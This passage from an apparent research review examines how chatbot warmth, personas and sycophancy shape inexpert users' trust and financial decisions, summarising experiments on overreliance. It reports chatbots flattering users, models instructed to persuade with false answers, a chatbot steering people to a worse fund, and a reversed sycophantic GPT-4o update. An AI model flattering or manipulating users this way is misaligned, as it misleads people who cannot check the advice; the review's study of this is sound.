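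A simple model shows when this selects for worse answers. Suppose raters compare a lively answer that contains an error with a plain answer that is right. They notice the error in a share *c* of cases and then choose the plain answer. Otherwise they choose the lively one with probability *p*. The lively answer wins with probability

(1 − *c*)·*p*

If *p* is 0.6, a mild preference, raters choose the wrong answer more than half the time when they notice fewer than one error in six. Experts would probably notice more than that in their own field, but people with no knowledge of bonds or drug interactions might not. If they don't, training on their ratings would push the model towards lively but wrong answers.

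In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. It ranked near the top, but the version Meta released for download ranked far lower. This suggests that tuning for conversation can win votes. Votes do not measure accuracy, so the case does not show that the popular version gave worse answers.

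Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In one example from *Expert Personas*, a model wrote a request for feedback on a report, and an automated judge scored it 7 out of 10. The judge gave a 9 to the version written with a writer's persona and a tidier layout. OpenAI reversed a change of this kind after release, an update to GPT-4o's personality that had raised concerns about sycophancy.

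### Changing the tone afterwards

A friendly tone need not reduce accuracy if the facts are settled first. One model can work out the advice in plain language, and a second step can reword it, much as Yazan and colleagues turned neutral quiz answers into warm ones. Ibrahim's team also reworded replies to make its training data, and compared 50 of them, chosen at random, with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the rest could have contained a changed fact, so a company would want to check more than 50.

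If the rewrites were faithful, the models learned from warm replies that were as accurate as the originals, yet they became less accurate when writing warm replies themselves. In that case, the problem lies in composing the tone and the content at once, which rewording an existing reply avoids.

A more selective instruction may also be enough. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about everything, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it got its best score on those questions and lost at most about 1 point in arithmetic. Unlike an instruction, rewording gives a company a plain draft to compare with the friendly version, so it can easily see whether, for example, a warning that shares could fall by a third is missing.

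## Why inexpert users miss poor advice

People ask for advice because they lack the knowledge to decide for themselves, and they need much the same knowledge to judge the answer. For example, if a chatbot doesn't warn that shares can fall by a third, a saver who already knows this will notice the omission, but to one who doesn't, the answer will seem complete and friendly.

Inexpert users could wait to see how the advice turns out, but this can take decades, as with a pension, and even then they often can't tell whether the advice was good. If a share falls, the advice may have been poor or the company may have been unlucky. Someone who follows advice to leave a job never sees how staying would have gone.

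Without results to go by, people can still check whether an adviser agrees with what they already believe. How well this works depends on how much they know. Suppose a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *s*, an adviser does so with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agree) = *s·q* + (1 − *s*)·(1 − *q*)

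If one adviser's accuracy is higher than another's by *d*, a user whose own accuracy is *s* agrees with the better adviser more often by (2*s* − 1)·*d*. If the two advisers are right 80% and 40% of the time, a user who is right 90% of the time alone agrees with them on 74% and 42% of questions. She needs about 18 questions to have an 80% chance of telling which adviser she has, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A user who is right 55% of the time agrees with them on 53% and 49% of questions, and needs about 1,200. Someone who is right less than half the time agrees more often with the worse adviser.

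A sycophantic adviser does best on this test. Participants in the financial experiment probably had little besides this test to judge advisers by. They barely distinguished a personalised adviser from one that ignored their preferences.

### Trust won on easy questions

People may also judge an adviser on the questions they understand and apply that judgment to the rest. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) tested this with human advisers in *First Impressions Matter*. According to their 2014 working paper, *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, 1,274 Australian adults watched videos in which two actors, playing financial advisers, gave opposite recommendations on four topics. On each topic, one recommendation was right. Participants chose which recommendation to follow, and each right choice earned them an entry in a draw for A$50. All the actors used the same wording and similar gestures,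 so differences in manner can explain little of the result.

Two of the topics were easy (paying off credit card debt and merging several retirement accounts) and two were hard (fund fees and spreading money across many shares). In a pretest, almost half of people thought the bad advice about fees was correct, and about a third rejected the good advice. In the experiment, participants chose the right recommendation 83% of the time overall and more than 90% of the time for debt.

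Afterwards, participants compared the two advisers. Some advisers had given good advice on the easy topics, which came first and last, and bad advice on the two hard topics in between. Participants rated these advisers to be as trustworthy, competent and professional as those who had been right every time. Advisers who did the reverse were also right half the time, but participants trusted them less than any others except those who were always wrong.

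People who can't judge hard topics would rate the advisers on the easy topics alone, which would produce this pattern even if first impressions didn't matter. But the order of the advice also seemed to matter. Advisers who opened with good advice on an easy topic got higher ratings than those who opened with bad advice on one, even when the overall mix of good and bad advice was similar.

Agnew and colleagues explain this with a model by Fryer, Harms and Jackson, in which people interpret unclear evidence to fit what they already believe. Suppose a client starts with even odds that an adviser is good, and clearly good advice triples them to 3 to 1, or 75%. Advice she cannot judge should leave the odds unchanged. If she instead counts it as further evidence that the adviser is good, two such pieces raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. If the first piece of advice had been clearly bad, she would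 have counted the same two against the adviser, and the probability would have fallen to 4%. In a follow-up, *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (2018), Agnew and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of participants made choices consistent with this kind of learning.

When people could not judge the advice, they also looked for other signs of quality. Showing the label "Certified Financial Planner" made participants about 5% more likely to choose an adviser's recommendation at the first meeting. This cue is sensible if the qualification is real, but when people in a pretest ranked 11 credentials, the two ranked just below the genuine one were fake.

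Real clients may do worse than these participants. Agnew and colleagues cite a 2012 field study by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80% of consumers trusted the adviser they had met, although only 5% had received good advice by objective ratings. Participants in the video experiment heard a second adviser contradict the bad advice every time, whereas someone who consults a chatbot usually gets only one answer.

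### Chatbots with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave AI advisers a good or bad record and then measured whether people followed them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

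The adviser was a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. They varied whether it was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the participant's own answer.

The table shows how many participants adopted the AI adviser's answer to the fifth question.

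| Experiment | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Unsure, right or wrong | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Unsure, right or wrong | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people, including a group without conversations) | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
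| 3 | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (263 people, including a group with human advisers) | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The figures that Jones and colleagues highlight in their abstract come from Experiment 3, in which the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong and participants had been, on average, 95% sure of their own right answer. All four percentages therefore measure overreliance. The highest, 67%, was among people who had seen the adviser answer correctly four times.

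It was reasonable for these people to defer to the adviser, because they had just learned that it was right about all four questions and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. But the adviser's good record did not protect them from its first mistake. Good early advice had made Agnew's participants similarly vulnerable.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance (p = 0.351), so it is not evidence that people prefer an adviser that is always wrong. Jones and colleagues also arranged the first four questions so that participants were wrong about half of them and the adviser disagreed with half of their answers. Participants therefore could not judge the adviser's accuracy by whether it agreed with them.

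Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of their own answer. In Experiment 1, 61% adopted the adviser's answer after seeing it fail four times in a row, compared with the roughly 40% that the researchers estimated would have switched by chance. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer, but few participants seem to have done this.

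Even without feedback, people noticed some of the bad advice, but they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with participants on the first four questions, it changed their minds 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Participants also estimated afterwards that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors. Yet they followed the two advisers equally often on the fifth question.

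People can therefore notice poor advice on questions where they feel sure of themselves and still accept it where they don't. Across the four experiments, a true answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one to participants who were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive to those who were 50% sure. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

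Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, an OpenAI model, with participants acting as advisers. People ended up with the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% with a human. In first conversations where adviser and participant disagreed, the rates were 83% and 50%, so GPT-5 was more persuasive before it had a track record. But the human advisers were amateurs who wrote much shorter messages, so this does not show that people would prefer a chatbot to a professional.

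### Flattery, effort and expertise

Jones and colleagues also looked at which tactics were associated with successful persuasion, and flattery stood out. With other tactics held constant, it raised the odds that a participant would give in to the model by a factor of 1.83, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. When they looked at just the adviser's opening message, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success.

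Flattery is a possible link to personas, because the warm chatbots in other studies opened their answers with praise. But flattery was not randomly assigned here, and a model may flatter people who already seem willing to agree. Flattery also wasn't essential to persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive while using it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

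Participants with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, resisted persuasion better. The adviser's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. Self-rated expertise in a subject predicted more accurate answers but no greater resistance to persuasion. Jones and colleagues infer that willingness to think carefully may help more than expertise. Their data are a weak test of this because only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", and a physics student who remembers some mechanics is not comparable to a financial planner who hears bad advice about pensions.

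The main reason for caution is that the researchers instructed the models to persuade people and allowed them to use false information. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake has no such instruction and may correct itself when a user objects. In Experiment 3, the adviser changed 42% of answers when it argued in conversation but only 17% when it just stated an answer. The participants also earned nothing for being right. The percentages therefore show how often a model told to persuade can mislead people, and ordinary poor advice may mislead them less often.

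### How little users discriminate

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a chatbot that gave an answer and a short explanation but did not have to win an argument. Participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have tempting wrong answers. In the first study, 359 people worked either alone or with a chatbot they could consult. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, at random.

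People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time (an underreliance of 0.073) and wrong advice 79.8% of the time (an overreliance of 0.798).

If the advice is right half the time, the share of it that people handled correctly, by following right answers and rejecting wrong ones, is

(0.927 + 0.202) / 2 = 0.565

Tossing a coin over each piece of advice would score 0.5, and so would following all of it. The fact that a user followed an answer also reveals little about whether the answer was right. The probability rises only from 50% to

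0.927 / (0.927 + 0.798) = 54%

The 79.8% somewhat overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first. Many would have given it anyway, since people working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Access to the chatbot cut accuracy to 31.5% on the puzzles where it was wrong and raised it to 71.0% where it was right. The average is about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. Their confidence rose more than the extra accuracy justified, averaging 77% against 65% for people working alone.

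### Giving up "I don't know"

People who recognise that they don't know enough can leave their savings where they are or look for a professional. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that access to a chatbot almost eliminated this kind of restraint. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions about visual details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

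In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without the chatbot and 3% when they could consult it. Across the experiments, when people weren't paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the chatbot to 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

In the third study, when no money was at stake, people without the chatbot said "I don't know" to 32% of questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With the chatbot, they said "I don't know" to 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. The additional wrong answers replaced both admissions of ignorance and correct answers.

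Payment helped a little. When people won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question, they declined to answer 8% of questions with the chatbot and 41% without it. They also consulted the chatbot less often, and their share of right answers with it rose from 11% to 16%. Results were similar when the chatbot's answer appeared unasked.

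Under these stakes, people gain on average by answering if their chance of being right is above one half. Anyone who believed that the chatbot was usually right therefore had good reason to answer. Their mistake was to trust it on these questions, where they couldn't tell that it was wrong. The researchers also found that stronger current models answered most of the questions correctly much of the time. With an adviser that is usually right, people would get many more answers right if they stopped saying "I don't know", and this would do harm mainly on the questions that the adviser gets wrong. The experiments don't show whether people would be as ready to stop saying it with such an adviser.

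### What inexpert users ask

Lack of expertise can also make the advice worse, because a chatbot relies on what the user tells it. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the messages they would send to a chatbot for advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated the lives of people who followed the answers.

For each year of a simulated life, the researchers picked a message from a survey participant of similar age, income and employment, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered the message, and the researchers converted its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulated person then went through a year of possible pay rises, job losses and market swings, and the process started again.

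*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that people with low financial literacy included less information about their finances in their messages and got less personalised answers. Simulated people who followed those answers had about 5% less wealth at retirement than those who followed the answers given to people with high literacy, and were nearly $50,000 poorer by the age of 60.

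Inexpert users would have trouble noticing that they get worse advice. Each sees only the answer to their own message, which may be a sensible answer to a vague question. To see what is missing, they would need to know which facts a better question would have included.

The model recommended a smaller share of stocks to people with low literacy, which reduces expected wealth but may still be good advice for someone who could not cope with a large loss. The simulation treated each message as a separate request, so the model could not draw on earlier conversations. An adviser that asked good follow-up questions might close much of the gap, which makes asking about preferences especially valuable for inexpert users.

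The same study gives a strong reason not to turn these users away. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following the model's advice would bring most people closer to what economists recommend than their current behaviour does. About 40% of those who wrote messages had less than $10,000 in savings, while most simulated people over 30 built up a meaningful reserve. The model also discussed keeping money within easy reach in 83% of its answers, although only 6% of users had raised the subject. An inexpert user can therefore get worse advice than an expert would from the same chatbot and still be better off than managing alone.

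### How often people question answers

People could make up for some of their ignorance by asking a chatbot to justify its answers. Biswas and Lin studied how often users in real conversations questioned or disputed answers that contained something to check. The rate was 30.3% in conversations that users had chosen to share publicly and 25.2% in those from people who had agreed to have their chats recorded. These users may not be typical, and the scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations.

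The chatbots gave inexpert users little they could check. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. A user who reads that "studies show" an investment is safe, without the name of a study, can search for one alone or ask the same chatbot again.

Questioning the adviser may not help inexpert users much. Half of the participants in Jones's experiments asked their adviser probing questions, and the advisers still persuaded most of those who were unsure of their answers. A question gives a mistaken adviser another chance to argue, and an inexpert user has to judge that argument too. Biswas and Lin could not see whether people checked answers elsewhere, so their figures may understate how careful users are. The figures also do not show whether inexpert users ask fewer questions than experts.

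### When people do learn

In several of these experiments, people learned from experience which advisers to trust, but the conditions were favourable. Jones's participants relied less on bad advisers when an authoritative source told them the right answer straight after each conversation. They resisted best when they had also been sure of their own answer. An adviser that had already made four errors then persuaded only 21% of them, which was not significantly more than chance.

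Shaw and Nave's third study, with 450 people, combined immediate feedback with a payment for each right answer. With both, people rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them, and followed right advice slightly more often. By the same calculation as before, they handled 67% of the advice correctly, up from 54%. The chatbot's errors were random, so people could not tell from its record which answer would be wrong next. They probably improved by thinking harder about each puzzle, which they could do because the puzzles need little specialist knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a bond cannot work out whether a particular bond fund is too expensive just by concentrating.

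People have sometimes learned to recognise poor advisers without any feedback. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and learned to discount poor advisers. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can tell that an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is unreliable. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people can also learn from how confidently an adviser agrees with them, if their own answers are mostly right. Both methods require some knowledge of the subject, and they are harder to use when a chatbot can explain away an implausible answer.

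Some chatbot users get quick, clear feedback on the advice, such as a programmer who runs the code or a cook who tastes the soup. People who ask about pensions, insurance or a career usually do not. Even quick feedback can make users less careful when the adviser is good, because someone who has seen 19 right answers in a row has good reason to stop checking and will probably miss an error in the twentieth.

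In the weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues, participants who had to pay for feedback bought less of it when the adviser sounded confident. A confident chatbot might likewise lead people to seek less feedback and so miss that its advice is poor, but this is a guess, because none of the experiments on feedback with chatbots varied the persona.

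## From trust to acting on advice

Poor advice does harm only if people act on it. Someone can enjoy talking to a cheerful chatbot, say she trusts it, and still leave her savings where they are. The argument's last premise is that trust leads people to act on advice, and the experiment with extroverted and conscientious financial advisers did not test this.

### Why ratings and decisions differ

Researchers can ask people whether they trust an adviser, whether they intend to use it, or what they would decide after hearing its advice. They can also have people make decisions with real money. These measures can give different results. People risk nothing by saying they trust an adviser, while their decisions also depend on what the adviser recommends, what they wanted beforehand and the consequences of a mistake. For example, trust doesn't change a client's decision if the adviser recommends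 what the client was going to do anyway.

Intentions are closer to action than trust is, but they are still weak evidence of what people will do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found, in three experiments with 2,405 people, that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. That is worrying, but it doesn't show whether they were less likely to actually apologise.

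*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these steps separately. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, rated a belief about public policy, finance or health. Most then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. Afterwards they rated the belief again and could commit to an action, first in principle and then with money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so counting an adviser's tactics is a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

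### An assistant that argued against experts

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured trust, opinions and decisions in one experiment on style. It asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city that wants to build automatic flood barriers. Experts recommend a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

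The assistant gave every participant the same prewritten arguments against the experts. It did not recommend a decision, but it ended each answer by encouraging participants to re-evaluate the budget. It was warm with half of the participants, using emojis and praise such as "Great question". Independently of the assistant's warmth, half of the participants got answers tailored to their background, with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

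| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 41 of 68 (60%) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 42 of 73 (58%) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 44 of 78 (56%) |

The assistant that was neither warm nor tailored lowered confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone weakened this effect by 7.7 points (p = 0.022) and tailoring alone by 7.6 points (p = 0.025), after adjustment for participants' characteristics. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither (p = 0.285 for the difference). The researchers suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they tested neither idea.

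The study had less than an 80% chance of detecting effects this small, and statistically significant results from such studies tend to be overestimates. Averaged over tailored and untailored answers, warmth reduced the assistant's persuasive effect by only 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that warmth did not help the assistant persuade people than that it made the assistant less persuasive.

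Most people who first approved the budget later rejected it, whichever assistant they had. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it. Overall, approval fell from 71% to 33%, although average confidence in the experts fell only from 67 to 60. If people approved the budget whenever their confidence was above some fixed level, and the ratings followed a bell curve, a uniform fall of 7 points would have changed at most about 15% of decisions. So people can keep most of their confidence in experts and still reject their recommendations. A study that measured only confidence would have badly underestimated the change in decisions.

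Yazan and colleagues conclude that participants deferred to an AI over experts. Their experiment does not establish this, because every participant talked to the assistant. People who read the same arguments on a printed sheet might have switched just as often, especially if the sheet included repeated encouragement to reconsider. Participants also had no personal stake in the outcome, and neither side was right, so switching was not a mistake.

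Trust did not explain the effect of style either. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed emotional trust or trust in competence, and the estimated effects of style through trust were close to zero. People who rated the assistant higher on the competence scale were somewhat more likely to reject the budget (p = 0.040), while emotional trust made no significant difference. But on that scale participants rated whether the assistant was unbiased, honest and had integrity, so it measured belief in the assistant's honesty more than in its knowledge. Participants also rated their trust after deciding, so they may have called the assistant honest because they had just sided with it.

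People who reported knowing more about AI were more likely to follow the assistant (p = 0.008), though they rated its honesty lower. By a rough conversion, one more point on the five-point literacy scale would raise a typical approver's chance of switching from 57% to about 66%. The scale was based on how familiar people said they were with terms such as "hallucination" and "token", so it may partly reflect confidence. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that people who know the jargon are safer from bad advice.

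### What the missing effect can rule out

The similar decisions do not prove that style has no effect. With the tailored and untailored versions combined, 86 of 151 initial approvers switched after talking to a warm assistant (57.0%) and 80 of 140 after talking to a neutral one (57.1%). The standard error of the difference between two such shares is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

which is about 5.8 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 12 points fewer switches with the warm assistant to about 11 points more.

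The experiment makes a large effect of warmth unlikely in this task, but it would probably have missed a moderate one. If warmth raised switching by 10 points, a study of this size would have only about a 40% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would take roughly 1,100 participants.

In the earlier quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warmth made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and the results implied an increase of about 18 points. That is outside the range for the flood budget task, but the quiz estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been only a few points. The two results are therefore compatible with a small effect in both tasks or a larger one in quizzes alone.

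### Choosing a fund

The strongest evidence that chatbots can change paid decisions comes from the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues. In it, 2,300 people each decided how much of a regular income to invest, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. One provider charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value, the other 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests *x* units each time, the final value is proportional to

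(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee)

The first provider is better when *x* is below about 66.7, because 0.91(*x* − 2) is then greater than 0.97(*x* − 6). Above that, the second is better. This holds whatever the index does, so the same provider is better for everyone who invests a given amount, however cautious they are.

A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, promoted a randomly chosen provider. Some participants saw it presented as a neutral assistant. Others learned that it belonged to their bank, which might profit from their choice. A third group chatted with another participant who earned a commission for selling one of the funds, and a smaller group chatted with financial advisers.

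| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Knowing that the bank had an interest made no detectable difference.

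Doing well without advice gave little protection against bad advice. Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot argued for the worse fund. Some who chose correctly may not have understood the problem, because picking the fund with the lower percentage fee gave the right answer for this group.

When the neutral chatbot steered people towards the worse fund, they were only slightly less satisfied with its advice than the people it steered towards the better one (3.75 against 4.08 out of 5). A company that tracked only satisfaction scores could easily miss advice that had cut correct choices by almost half.

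However, little money was at stake. If the index grew at its average rate, choosing the wrong fund would have cost a participant less than 10 pence, and about 6 pence if they had invested everything. So people had little reason to check the chatbot's sums, and might be more careful with a pension.

The experiment also did not vary the chatbot's manner, so its transcripts are only suggestive. In them, the human advisers used more positive and self-assured language on average than the chatbot, yet persuaded people less. Differences in language and in the kinds of argument did not explain the chatbot's advantage. Within the conversations, a more positive tone went with slightly more success, but tone was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused that success.

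### Giving to charity

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern. They found a large difference in how people rated their advisers but detected no difference in what people did. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. About 150 people discussed this decision with GPT-5.5, a similar number discussed it with another participant, and the rest didn't discuss it with anyone.

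People rated the AI as more trustworthy and more rational than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, each by about 0.9 standard deviations. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences between these amounts was significant.

The results do not rule out an effect of AI advice on giving. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to about £1 more with AI advice, so the AI could have reduced donations by a third. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These favoured "no difference" by only 2.4 to 1 when comparing AI advice with no advice, and by 5.2 to 1 when comparing AI with human advice.

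Donations were most likely similar because the AI and human advisers gave similar recommendations. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When asked directly how it would split the money, the same model gave everything to charity all 20 times, so it must have adapted its advice to the person in each conversation. It endorsed the person's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser that people trust more will not change their behaviour more if it mostly endorses what they already plan to do.

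### Why one chatbot moved people and the other did not

Unlike the charity chatbot, the fund chatbot had instructions to promote one option. The choices also differed, since few people can tell at a glance which combination of fees is cheaper, but most have some idea of how much they want to give away. In the charity experiment, the amount people had planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave after it.

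Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a chatbot can change people's decisions without being told to take a side. They gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, most with money at stake, including investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first reported which way they leaned. Some then discussed the task with an ordinary chatbot, which offered more arguments for their leaning than against it.

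Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. In tasks with a right answer, their accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The chatbot evidently gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias towards agreeing with them. The effect was about the same in moral and non-moral tasks, so the moral side of giving to charity probably does not explain why donations stayed the same.

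Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic version of the chatbot, with an added instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". It drew people away from their initial leaning less than the ordinary version did (p < 0.001), and its users' choices were not detectably different from those of people who had no chat.

This is unusually good evidence that a short instruction about an adviser's attitude can change paid choices. But the instruction changed the arguments as well as the tone, so the effect can't be attributed to tone alone. Participants also found the sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. The better-liked chatbot moved people further from their starting positions, but it also gave them more balanced arguments, which could explain both its popularity and its influence.

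### Chatting instead of filling in a form

Older research supports this worry more strongly. In *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, Hildebrand and Bergner (2020) studied automated investment services before today's language models were common. Private investors answered the same questions about their finances and attitude to risk, either on a static form or in a chat. In most of the experiments, the chat version added emoticons and short acknowledgements such as "Great, thanks!"

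In an investment game with 309 people, those who had used the chat invested 62.7% of their play money in the recommended portfolio, compared with 55.7% for those who had used the form (p < 0.05). One randomly drawn participant would receive 1% of any profit in real money. Since the rules rewarded profits and mentioned no penalty for losses, investing more was not necessarily unwise.

Another experiment, with 154 people, tested whether clients would accept a portfolio that did not suit them. The system assessed each person's attitude to risk, then recommended a portfolio heavy in shares to cautious investors and one with few shares to adventurous investors. Of the people who used the chat, 73.4% accepted the recommendation, compared with 40.0% of those who used the form. The difference was about the same for cautious and adventurous investors.

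This result shows greater overreliance, but not necessarily poorer judgement. Nobody in that experiment received a suitable portfolio, so people who used the chat may have been more willing to accept any recommendation, including a good one. "Unsuitable" was also a crude category, because the system split people at the midpoint of the risk scale, and an investor near the middle could reasonably have accepted either portfolio.

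In a further experiment, people who had used the chat put more money into actively managed investments, as the system advised, although these carried higher fees. A warning that the system might act in the company's interest did not significantly change this, much like the disclosure about the bank in the fund experiment.

Hildebrand and Bergner argue that the chat worked by increasing emotional trust, which was higher among its users in all four experiments. People who trusted the system more followed its advice more, but the researchers did not vary trust, and in the investment game they measured it only after people had invested. The chat also took nearly twice as long as the form (288 seconds against 162), and people may value advice more after putting more effort into getting it. Above all, the three experiments on investors' choices had no plain chat for comparison, so they do not show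 how much of the effect came from the acknowledgements and emoticons and how much came from having a conversation at all.

### How much style adds

AI advice can therefore change decisions a great deal, but there is much weaker evidence that an adviser's style adds to this effect. The share of correct choices differed by 53 percentage points depending on whether the neutral chatbot promoted the better or the worse fund. People made almost the same decisions with a warm flood assistant as with a neutral one, with a margin of error of 11 or 12 percentage points. None of these experiments on decisions tested an extroverted persona, so they don't show how one would affect behaviour.

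The fund experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could have a lively chatbot and a plain one promote the same worse fund with the same arguments, then measure both trust and choices. If about 35% of people chose correctly with the plain chatbot, a study with around 330 people per chatbot would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% with the lively one. Detecting a fall to 30% would take about 1,400 people per chatbot, whereas only 31 people compared the extroverted and conscientious advisers.

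## Offering advisory agents to people without expertise

Companies have to choose an advisory agent's manner before researchers have settled how much manner matters. Many of their users will not ask a professional. In a Gallup poll that Kapadia and colleagues cite, 32% of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had consulted a professional adviser, and 73% had done research on the internet.

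### The case for an engaging adviser

Investors pay professional fund managers who, after fees, do worse on average than the market. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, attribute this to anxiety. Many people know little about finance and are too nervous to take risks alone, so they leave their money in the bank. A manager they trust calms them, much as a doctor calms a patient, and they buy shares, which earn more on average than bank deposits. In their account, this trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and "schmoozing", and depends little on past results. An AI adviser with a likeable persona could provide some of the same comfort.

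In their model, a client puts a share *x* of her wealth into a risky investment. On average it returns *R* more than a bank account, its variance is *σ*, and the manager charges a fee *f*. The client chooses *x* to maximise

*x*·(*R* − *f*) − (*a*/2)·*x*²·*σ*

where *a* is her anxiety, which is lower with a manager she trusts. Her best choice is

*x* = (*R* − *f*) / (*a*·*σ*)

Suppose shares return 5 percentage points more than the bank, with a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%). With a free manager and an anxiety of 5, she puts 25% of her money into shares, which adds 1.25 points to her expected return. If a manager she trusts more halves her anxiety and charges 1%, she puts in 40%, which adds 1.6 points after the fee. She expects to earn more and worries less, even though she is paying for an investment the free manager also offers.

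Weber, Germann and Loos tested the theory in a laboratory in *Trust and Delegated Investing*. Participants first played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Investors then took substantially more risk with managers who had returned more, even when those managers charged higher fees. Because the investors might have been rewarding generosity, the researchers ran a second experiment with different people to reduce that motive, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees*.

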